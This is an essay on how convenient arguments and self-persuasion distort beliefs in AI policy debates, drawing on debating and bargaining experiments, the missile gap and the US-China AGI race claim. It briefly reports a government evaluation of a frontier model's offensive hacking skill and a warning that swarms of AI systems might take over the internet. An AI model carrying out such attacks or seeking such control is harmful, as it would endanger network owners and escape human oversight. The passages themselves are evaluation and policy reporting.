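# How strategically convenient arguments distort beliefs in AI policy debates

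## What makes an argument convenient, and why that matters

An argument is convenient if the person or group making it would benefit from its acceptance, whether or not it is sound. Convenient arguments are common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy because companies, governments and campaigners stand to gain or lose a great deal from the rules lawmakers write, and most lawmakers cannot check the technical claims themselves.

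One such claim is that a company has built an AI model too dangerous to release to the public. A company that says this tells customers and investors that its product is capable, and also looks responsible. It gets these benefits whether or not the model is dangerous.

In 2019 OpenAI made a mild version of the claim that a model was too dangerous to release. The model was GPT-2, which generates text. OpenAI held back the largest version for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which could only cover the smaller versions already in circulation. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but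 questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the gradual release as a way to set a precedent for higher-stakes research. That precedent may have been worth setting, even though the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release was probably false.

In April 2026 the claim came back with much better evidence. Anthropic, a rival company that Clark had since co-founded, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time). The company worried about the model's skill at hacking and gave it only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA according to Fortune (2026). The AI Security Institute, a British government body, then tested it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking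 exercises. Every model had failed at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The results still support much of what Anthropic had said, at least about organisations with weak security.

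The latest version is hard to assess either way. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026). Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026) reports that the internal debate extends to whether to train new frontier models at all. Many insiders sharing a worry is some evidence, but the public has not seen these models, and testimony about them is no substitute for the kind of test that Mythos went through.

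### Evidential support and persuasive utility

Evidential support is how much more probable a claim becomes once a listener considers the evidence and how someone gathered it. Persuasive utility is how much a claim helps its speaker win agreement, money or votes, whether or not it is true. The claim "too dangerous to release" had considerable persuasive utility when applied to GPT-2 in 2019 and to Mythos in 2026, but its evidential support was weak for GPT-2 and fairly strong for Mythos.

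An argument's persuasiveness can differ from its truth because persuasiveness depends on what listeners already fear, which bill is before them, and who would bear the burden if they agree. None of those is a fact about the AI model under debate. Advocates still have some reason to prefer sound arguments, since one that opponents can easily refute wins few votes. That incentive is weakest when nobody can check a claim, which is routine in AI policy because many claims are about systems that do not exist yet or that a company has not released.

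Conversely, some true and well-supported claims are rarely made because they help nobody who has an audience.

### How usefulness shapes belief

The simplest way for a useful argument to become widely believed is through repetition. Advocates try out many arguments and keep the ones that work, and their allies copy those. After a few years the public has heard the effective arguments many times and the others hardly at all, even if every advocate reasons without error.

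In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams uses economics to explain why some arguments are so popular. People often want to believe things for reasons other than truth, such as loyalty to a group. But they can't simply choose what to believe; no sum of money could make a person believe that 2 + 2 = 5. They need what look like real reasons, and when many people want the same belief, others compete to supply those reasons in return for money, attention or status. The suppliers can do this without realizing it. Williams draws his supporting evidence from political media, including the finding that American newspapers give more space to scandals in the party their readers oppose. He acknowledges that the theory is speculative, and the newspaper evidence applies to AI policy only by analogy.

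Convenience can also distort beliefs more privately, through the way people look for evidence. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) defines rationalization as a process in which something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, inclines a person toward a conclusion and then biases that person's search for justifications and assessment of them. For example, an employee of an AI company who doesn't want it regulated might read a study of the company's failures line by line, looking for a flaw in the method, but accept a flattering study after reading only its summary. The first study may well be flawed, but the employee's judgment is still biased because they didn't look for flaws in the second.

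Governments often favour the remedy of publishing performance statistics and letting the public judge. This strategy assumes that readers can draw the correct inference from simple figures. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, a study of how people read evaluations of AI in three policy areas, identifies motivated reasoning as a direct challenge to that assumption.

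Finally, people come to believe the positions they have to argue. Experimenters have measured this effect, called self-persuasion. The biologist Robert Trivers, whose hypothesis Williams reports, proposed that people lean toward self-serving beliefs because holding them helps to convince others. A person who argues one thing and believes another must keep the two apart and risks exposure. The psychologist Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational*, describes a related sequence in which people act, concoct the beliefs that would have made the act rational, and then often adjust their own beliefs to match. A lobbyist who takes a job for the salary could similarly come to fully believe the employer's position within a year or two.

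A person can repeat a popular argument, search lopsidedly for evidence or talk themselves into a position while believing every word, whereas a liar asserts what they believe to be false. *Why smart people make weak arguments*, an essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a Boston University group whose members disagree with one another about AI, applies this distinction to the heads of AI companies. One of its examples is OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans). OpenAI profits if investors believe the statement, but Kumar and colleagues think it more likely that such executives have convinced themselves than that they are deceiving anyone.

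They find the same thing among the industry's opponents, whose claims are often accurate yet incomplete. Critics point out that a chatbot query consumes about ten times as much energy as a Google search did in 2019. Kumar and colleagues accept the figure but note that both quantities are tiny. By their estimate, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American's whole footprint. Their numbers cover only text queries, and they concede that the industry's overall growth is a more serious worry. Still, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the critics' comparison, even though it omits how little energy is involved. Williams reports a similar pattern in the research on news media, where slant comes mostly from selection and emphasis and only rarely from false reports.

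### The genetic fallacy, and what motive is good for

Although interest can distort belief in many ways, rejecting a claim because it came from an interested party is an example of the genetic fallacy. The chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), in a handbook called *Bad Arguments*, classes this fallacy as an error of relevance, because how a claim arose may be informative but need not determine whether the claim is true. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but experiments have since confirmed the ring structure so firmly that its origin in a dream makes no difference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, explains the error as confusing the original cause of a belief with the sum of the evidence now known for and against it.

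Most claims in AI policy have little direct evidence behind them, so their source matters. Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, uses a friend's phrase, "the genetic heuristic", for the legitimate practice of considering where a claim came from. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. Facts about a speaker are relevant when the speaker asks to be believed on their word. If the speaker offers an argument instead, its logic holds or fails regardless of who made it, though the speaker's reliability can still affect how far to trust the premises.

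Claude Mythos moved from one category to the other within weeks. When Anthropic announced the model, outsiders had mainly the company's word to go on, so it was reasonable to ask what the company stood to gain. That question mattered much less once the AI Security Institute had tested the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood observes in *That Mythos moment* that the institute's job was "not to judge Anthropic's motives" but to find out whether the model was a real step up. The institute had been measuring models' hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on the same tests.

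Even when everything a speaker says is true, knowing the speaker's motive also helps a listener guess what was left out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a salesman, a "clever arguer", whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but does not require full disclosure. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but a salesman with enough signs to choose from could find something encouraging to say about any box, even an empty one. Evidence selected in this way, by someone who wants a particular conclusion, is called filtered evidence. A listener has to take into account that a salesman with this incentive chose to mention the stamp, and how far that weakens the evidence depends on the rule he used to choose. A companion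 essay, *The Bottom Line*, contrasts him with a curious investigator who examines the box before writing down a conclusion. Different signs would have changed the investigator's conclusion but not the salesman's, which depends only on which box's owner paid him more.

Like a salesman, a company that publishes some of its safety tests can choose the evidence that helps its case, and so can a campaigner who compiles alarming incidents. A sensible reader asks both of them what evidence they left out.

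Yudkowsky also warns against overusing the idea, since people can dismiss any argument by calling it filtered. The warning applies most to people who already follow a dispute. They know their own side's best points, so they learn nothing new when an opponent leaves those points out, and they still have to account for the opponent's uncomfortable facts. Someone new to the dispute who has heard only one side has much better reason to be wary.

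### Everyone has one

AI companies are an obvious source of convenient arguments, because claims that AI is very powerful or very dangerous both make their products look impressive. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two firms trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are safe enough. Investors make convenient arguments too. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that when the US government began delaying access to new models, Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". The clear rules Pincus wants would suit a shareholder in both companies, and they may also be good policy.

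Officials who have promised growth benefit if the dangers of AI turn out to be hype. Safety campaigners attract donors and recruits by describing those dangers. Kumar and colleagues point out that AI threatens the income and standing of its critics in universities and the arts, and they quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's quip that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But they also grant that these critics are experts on the institutions they say AI is damaging. The critics' position could sharpen their judgement or distort it, and only examining their arguments can show which.

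An accusation of bias can also be a convenient argument. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded to a post by Jack Clark by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules to serve a private firm. If Sacks was right, nobody needed to answer Clark's warnings about AI systems that their makers do not fully understand. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) called the charge "a convenient line" for those in government and industry who want faster development, and judged Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to be sincere. This is one experienced reporter's impression, and even if it is correct,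 people who have persuaded themselves of something are also sincere, so sincerity cannot show that the warnings are true.

A year later the same company faced nearly the opposite charge. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin argued that Anthropic simply wanted to win the race to superintelligence. His evidence included a $500 billion order for compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Amodei replied by listing what Anthropic had given up for the sake of caution, beginning with a Mythos-class model that it had trained by February and kept from the public until June. Giving up four months of sales is decent evidence that Anthropic's concern is more than marketing, but it has no bearing on whether Amodei was right to warn, as the report says he did, that swarms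 of AI systems might take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Yudkowsky advises people to be most suspicious of attacks on a belief's origins when they already dislike the belief, and to give technical arguments priority wherever they exist. Competitors seldom have much reason to follow this advice. In April 2026, Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. By September, OpenAI had rated its own model, Astra, as reaching a "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and it announced that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first.

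## Evidence that advocates come to believe their own arguments

It is hard to show that arguing for a position makes people believe it, because most people argue for positions they already hold. A lobbyist who thinks AI regulation is harmful may have formed that opinion on the job, or may have taken the job because of it. Spamann (2024) describes the same difficulty in research on lawyers, whose judgements lean toward their own side but who have some choice about which side to work for. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people a side to argue and then checking whether their beliefs shift toward it.

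### Debaters who argue an assigned side

Competitive debating tournaments assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had more than two years of experience on average. They argued 19 motions, including whether to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement and whether to break up technology companies that own both a platform and products on it.

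In each round the organisers announced the motion, and debaters had 15 minutes to prepare for their side without research. They answered a survey just before the debate, argued for an hour, and answered another survey before hearing who had won. Everyone knew that the sides were assigned at random, so being told to defend a motion was no reason to think better of it.

The surveys measured three things. Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For the motion on freedom of movement, one such statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the probability that one side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Because this excluded their own debate, their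 answers reflected how strong they thought the case was rather than how well they expected to speak. Finally, they split up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side.

Debaters could have pretended to believe their own side in the survey, so the economists paid for accuracy. Someone who reported a probability *r* won a cash prize with probability 1 − (*R* − *r*)², where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. For example, a report of 0.7 gave a 91% chance of the prize if the statement was true and a 51% chance if it was false. For a debater who believed the statement with probability *p*, the overall chance of winning was *p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²). The slope of this expression in *r* is 2(*p* − *r*), so the chance is highest when *r* equals *p*, and a debater who shaded the answer toward their own side would win less money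 on average. This gave debaters a reason to answer honestly, though economists still disagree about whether people respond to such rules as the theory predicts.

At the start of each tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the debaters who would later argue for and against them held the same factual beliefs on average. Fifteen minutes of preparation made the two sides' average beliefs diverge.

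| What debaters reported | Gap between sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of factual statements that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Probability that the motion's supporters win in other rooms | 5.9 points (6.9 at the online tournaments) | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
| Donation to the charity that favours the motion, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 of a step | 0.2 of a step |

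The gaps in factual belief and in confidence are many times larger than chance would produce. The donation gap before the debate is not distinguishable from zero overall. It was clearer at the in-person tournaments, at about 0.3 of a step, and absent online. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed the donation question, which was the last and most complicated. On this evidence, arguing a side shifts what people think is true, and how strong they think the case is, more reliably than it shifts how much they will donate.

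To find out which side's beliefs had moved, the economists compared the debaters with the adjudicators of the online debates, who knew the motions and answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend. On a scale where higher numbers favour the motion, the adjudicators averaged 54.6, debaters for the motion 60.5 and debaters against it 51.5. Both sides had drifted from the neutral judgement, by about 6 points for those in favour and 3 for those against. This drift also made the debaters less accurate. They had about a 65 or 66% chance of winning the prize for a factual question, compared with 69% for the adjudicators.

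### What an hour of opposing arguments did

Hearing the other side's arguments mostly didn't correct the beliefs debaters had formed while preparing their own. The factual gap narrowed slightly and the confidence gap widened slightly, and neither change was statistically significant. The study was probably large enough to detect a halving of the factual gap, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. The day after most of the debates, debaters again answered factual questions about all the motions, and the factual gap was still about 80% of its size right after the debates.

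The debaters were about as convinced of their own side after the debates as before, even though they had listened to the other side. In the online tournaments, the average number of opposing arguments they could name rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

The gap in beliefs between debaters assigned to opposite sides survived the debates, but the gap between debaters with different politics shrank. Before the debates, debaters whose politics fitted a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it, whichever side they had to argue, compared with 1.4 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the debates didn't reinforce the political gap because many people were arguing against their own politics, while the gap between assigned sides survived because debaters spent the hour defending their side. If that explanation is right, hearing opponents changes people's minds,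 but less so when they have to answer those opponents.

Higher stakes made little clear difference either. At the online tournaments, the economists offered a 5-euro prize for some questions and a 50-euro prize for others, again at random. The gap in factual beliefs was about 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The confidence gap fell from 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The safest reading is that a tenfold larger prize did not eliminate self-persuasion but may have reduced it, particularly for confidence. Even 50 euros is a modest sum, and the economists calculated that the bias cost debaters only about 2 euros per question in expected winnings, so they had little reason to notice it.

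Experience narrowed the factual gap, from 10 points among less experienced debaters to about 4 among more experienced ones, but the confidence gap was around 6 points in both groups. The debating community was aware of the problem. When the economists asked adjudicators to predict the gaps, the adjudicators overestimated the factual one, at 10.5 points against an actual 7.8, and came very close on confidence.

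### Why it happens

Schwardmann and colleagues find support for two mechanisms. The better supported one is lopsided preparation. During their 15 minutes, debaters thought of, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and about half an argument more that they considered very strong. Preparing this way makes sense for a debater, but debaters then judge the question by the arguments that come to mind and forget that they selected those arguments themselves. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounts for 44% of the shift in confidence but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs. (The figure for donations is 58%, but there was hardly any shift to explain.) Most of the change in factual beliefs therefore has some other source, or at least one that a count of arguments doesn't capture.

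Trivers proposed the other mechanism, that belief helps people persuade. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs fitted their side. The pattern held even for beliefs measured before the tournament, when debaters did not yet know which side they would argue, so the task of arguing could not have influenced those beliefs. But the association was weak and fell short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and Schwardmann and colleagues describe it as only indicative. Even a firmer result would leave open whether people persuade themselves because it helps them persuade others or whether that advantage is a by-product of one-sided preparation.

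### How large the effect is

Laboratory experiments on self-persuasion had reported much bigger effects. Researchers compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average laboratory effect at 0.87 standard deviations and their own at 0.18, about a fifth as large. The donation question lowers their average considerably. The gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 30% of the laboratory effect.

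There are two reasons to trust the smaller number. Journals are more likely to print large effects, and researchers who design a laboratory task often choose a topic on which people are easy to sway. Topic also mattered a lot at the tournaments. The effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, while for a motion about seizing empty homes it was, if anything, in the opposite direction. A study of any single controversy could therefore have found an effect far from the average, and nobody has run one on AI policy.

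### Mock lawsuits

The best-known of the laboratory studies is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995), in which pairs of people bargained over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. Autor describes the procedure in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. They guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement would be fair. Then they had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the payment was the judge's award of $30,560.

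The experimenters varied only when each pair learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant. Some pairs learned before reading the testimony, and others learned after they had read it and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles while they read disagreed more about the case and settled less often. If people were simply bluffing for their side, the timing should not have affected the bargaining, because every pair had the same facts and the same thing at stake by the time it started. People seem to find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise a fair judgement after making it.

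Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less frequent, but the effect was substantially smaller. When they pooled their evidence in a Bayesian analysis, the hypothesis of no effect received most of the probability. They still judge the replication a success, because the results point the same way as the original and the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounts for the whole effect on settlement. That judgement seems generous for the settlement result, but the evidence about beliefs replicated better. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the effect on people's views of a fair settlement was 1.09 standard deviations in the original study and 0.65 in the replication, and the effect on their predictions of the judge's award was 0.93 in the original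 and 0.39 in the replication. Both replication effects are still larger than the average effects at the debating tournaments.

In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, reduced the bias by asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. They assigned roles to 98 business students and gave this exercise to half of the pairs. Among the pairs who did not do it, plaintiffs expected the judge to award about $22,000 more than defendants did, and 35% failed to settle. Among those who did, the difference was under $5,000, and 4% failed to settle. With only 49 pairs these figures are rough, but they fit the finding about lopsided preparation, since the exercise makes advocates consider arguments they would not otherwise look for.

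In earlier research by the same group, merely telling disputants about the bias had not worked. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This helps explain the adjudicators' accurate predictions, since people are quite good at anticipating self-persuasion in others.

The participants in these lawsuits played the injured motorcyclist or the driver, who stand to gain or lose directly. A lobbyist is more like the lawyer, who argues on someone else's behalf. Spamann tested law students acting as advocates on a legal question and found that they leaned toward their side after 40 minutes or less with the case. A simple intervention did not remove the bias, so the success with the business students may not extend to such advocates. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a simulated injury case with 468 students at twelve American law schools, write that earlier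 work shows lawyers and law students are, on average, prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness.

### How people read evidence about AI

None of these experiments concerned AI. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, the political scientists Hemesath and Tepe did study AI, but they tested people reading evidence rather than people arguing a case. They asked German adults to interpret small tables of figures about three uses of AI: issuing parking permits, driving cars, and predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. The parking experiment had 1,692 participants, and a separate sample of 2,464 covered cars and prisoners.

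Participants saw a table of satisfaction figures and had to choose which of two options did better. In one version, 348 applicants for a parking permit were satisfied with human clerks and 98 were dissatisfied, while 202 were satisfied with a fully automated AI system and 41 were not. The AI system did better, with 83% satisfied against 78% for the clerks, although the clerks had more satisfied applicants in total. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the clerks did better. A comparison group saw the figures labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", with no mention of AI.

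Participants had already filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI. With neutral labels, those attitudes made no difference to how often people got the parking question right. With the AI labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the neutral group to answer correctly when the right answer strongly suited their attitudes, and more than 20 points less likely when it strongly went against them. Enthusiasts and sceptics both misread the numbers in favour of their own views. Results were similar for self-driving cars. For reoffending, unwelcome figures made people worse at the task, but welcome ones did not make them better.

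Participants' views on *regulating* AI mattered less. They had no clear effect for parking permits and an uncertain one for cars, although unwelcome results about reoffending cut accuracy by up to 15 points. Hemesath and Tepe interpret this to mean that feelings about AI are more deeply held than opinions on policy. The weaker effects may partly be due to how they measured views on regulation. Their questions on the topic correlated so poorly with one another that they used only one, and the effects were stronger when they tried a different one from the same set.

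The task was also hard. Only 52% of answers in the parking experiment were correct, barely better than chance, so many participants may have been guessing, and attitudes can easily influence a guess. Hemesath and Tepe raise another possibility, that some people doubted the source when a table showed an unwelcome result. Giving less weight to a study one has reason to distrust is not irrational, though the question asked for neutral arithmetic and left little room for doing so. They suggest repeating the experiment with tables credited to a scientific body or to a partisan think tank.

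The study covered one country. Its participants were ordinary citizens whose attitudes were formed before the survey, so it can't show that arguing about AI creates a bias. It does show that an existing bias can distort how people interpret evidence about AI, even when that evidence is only four numbers.

### The missile gap

Debaters argue a case for only an hour. The "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better example, because an interested group argued the same case for years about a quantity that somebody eventually counted.

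The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. American officials and politicians began to fear that the Soviets would soon have many more such missiles than the United States. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this feared missile gap in the 1960 presidential election.

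The armed services disagreed about how big the Soviet missile force was, and each service's estimate suited its budget. The Air Force ran the American bombers and long-range land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best reason to buy more of them. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. In the national estimate of June 1961, Air Force intelligence put the Soviet force at about 120 launchers. The Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. The agencies' main estimate was between 50 and 100.

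Photographs from the new Corona reconnaissance satellites then settled most of the argument. National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61, of 21 September 1961, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast no marked increase in the following months. Air Force intelligence dissented, but its figure had come down to about 50. Historians now usually put the number at four.

So the Air Force's June figure was about thirty times too high, and the Army and Navy were roughly right. Those two services were interested parties too, since a low estimate was as convenient for them as a high one was for the Air Force. Anyone in 1960 who discounted every estimate that served its author's budget would have rejected the accurate one too. Interest alone did not produce the error. Each service could defend the number it preferred because the agencies had no count of the missiles. They had few photographs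 of the places where missiles might be, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his rockets, and the 1958 estimate was mostly about what Soviet factories *could* build.

It is harder to say whether the Air Force believed its number. Its dissent in September, after the satellite photographs, is what one would expect from officers who had persuaded themselves, but also from officers protecting a budget request. The estimates were classified, but their readers included the people who decided what to buy, so secrecy doesn't establish that the Air Force was sincere. The debaters had a financial incentive to report their real beliefs, and the Air Force had nothing comparable. The same doubt applies to AI forecasts that happen to fit the forecasters' policy aims.

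### How groups become captive to a threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder offers a theory of how exaggeration can trap the people who do it. He wants to explain why great powers so often keep expanding or arming after it has stopped doing them any good. He starts with groups, such as military services, colonial lobbies and heavy industry, that gain directly from expansion while everyone else shares the cost. These groups are well organised and know more about the subject than the public does, so they can spread convenient stories about security, typically that one small defeat will lead to a series of others, or that the enemy will be unbeatable unless the country acts soon. Because no single group can get its way alone, they support one another's projects in exchange for support for their own, and the coalition ends up committed to more than any member wanted.

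Snyder calls the later stage "blowback". A public that has accepted the story punishes leaders who back down. Younger officials learn the story as fact from people who once used it to win support, and some of those people come to believe it themselves. He thinks the process goes furthest where a few concentrated interests dominate politics, as in imperial Germany and in Japan before the Second World War. Democracies with open debate are better protected, though not immune.

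Snyder's theory covers more than self-persuasion. A government can keep acting on an exaggerated threat even when none of its ministers believes in it, because admitting the exaggeration would lose them an election. His evidence also comes from a handful of countries, and he had to interpret it after the fact, so it can't separate belief from political necessity as the debating study does. But the theory also explains how institutions pass on convenient beliefs over time, so that someone can inherit one without having gone through the process that distorted it.

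In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply Snyder's idea to AI. They compare the technology industry's lobbying about competition with China to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. They think some of those involved probably believe what they say and others may be exaggerating the danger on purpose. They make the comparison in one sentence and don't test it.

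### What carries over to AI advocates

People who argue about AI for a living differ from debaters mainly in that they choose their side. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control is more likely to join a safety organisation, and someone who expects it to cure diseases is more likely to join a company that builds it. Their beliefs would match their employers' interests even if nobody ever persuaded themselves of anything. Critics on every side point out this match, but it is poor evidence that any particular person is biased. The experiments give reason to expect advocates' beliefs to shift somewhat further after they choose, but no way to tell how much of an advocate's conviction comes from that shift.

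AI advocates also argue the same side for years, whereas a debater might argue opposite sides of similar motions on the same day. The debating study followed its subjects for two days at most. Longer advocacy could well produce a larger shift, because each new speech or report adds arguments for one side, and because colleagues and donors would notice a change of mind. The debaters' political disagreements faded while their assigned ones persisted, which is some evidence for this effect. But an advocate also has time over ten years to meet good objections and see predictions fail, which could reduce the shift. No experiment can assign people to an AI company or a campaign group for a decade, so the long-run effect is guesswork.

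Mistakes are harder to catch in AI policy than at the tournaments. The economists could look up the correct answer to every factual question the debaters answered. Many disputed claims about AI concern systems that nobody has built, so an advocate can hold a mistaken view for a long time before anything contradicts it. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, until satellites could photograph the launch sites, but nobody can yet observe how an AI system will behave in 2030.

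Some findings should carry over fairly well to AI policy debates. Expertise is unlikely to protect AI advocates from overconfidence, since experienced debaters grew just as overconfident in their side as less experienced ones. Public debates are unlikely to bring advocates closer to agreement, though they may help an audience that has no case to defend. People who hear about the bias tend to see it only in their opponents, so an advocate's assurance that they have thought carefully about conflicts of interest is weak evidence that they have avoided it. Exercises that force people to state the weaknesses of their own case look more promising, at least for those with a direct stake.

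The 7-point gap at the tournaments is the distance between two opposing sides, so each side needs to shift by only 3 or 4 points to produce it. If a lobbyist and a campaigner would both put the chance of some AI disaster at 30% when they had no side to defend, a shift of that size would leave them at around 26% and 34%. People who argue publicly about AI are often much further apart than that. Either years of advocacy multiply the effect many times over, which nobody has shown, or most of the disagreement comes from what people believed before they took sides and from the evidence they have seen since.

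## The claim that China is racing the United States to AGI

The claim that China is racing the United States to AGI is at least nine years old. It is harder to check than the claim of a missile gap was because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than missiles.

Sam Altman made one of the earliest versions of this claim. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker (quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*) that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When officials pressed him for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several more meetings and told one official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. Altman says he does not recall describing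 Chinese efforts "in exactly this way".

One official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Other outlets reported stronger conclusions. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made the claim up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence officials found no evidence of such a project. The official's quoted words don't establish either of these, since a sales pitch can be true. Still, Altman gave his listeners almost no reason to believe his alarming claim, because he asked for billions on the strength of it and couldn't name a source.

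He may have been exaggerating something real. In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. But that was a public industrial strategy, which is very different from a secret project to build AGI.

### How one claim became four

The 2017 plan alarmed people in American technology and defence, who took it as proof that China meant to compete. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Washington's general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed around 2021 and 2022 to a worry that China might gain "unspecified advantages" if it reached AGI first. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three more ideas became popular in policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first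 would dominate for good. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

This report uses "the race claim" to mean that the United States and China are competing to build AGI first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. It combines at least four claims: China competes in AI, its government is trying to build AGI, it has mounted a crash programme to do so, and whoever gets there first will stay ahead. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that people usually debate the race itself and leave the other assumptions unexamined. The word "race" makes those assumptions easy to overlook. For example, the White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but the prize it described was the world's largest AI ecosystem, which a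 country could have without reaching AGI.

China clearly competes in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that estimates of the American lead range from three to 18 months. He adds that some American companies privately admit they will run Chinese models, despite their discomfort, because these cost about 5% as much as American ones. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes of a "barely controlled" AI race between two superpowers, and he is right at least in the sense that China is competing.

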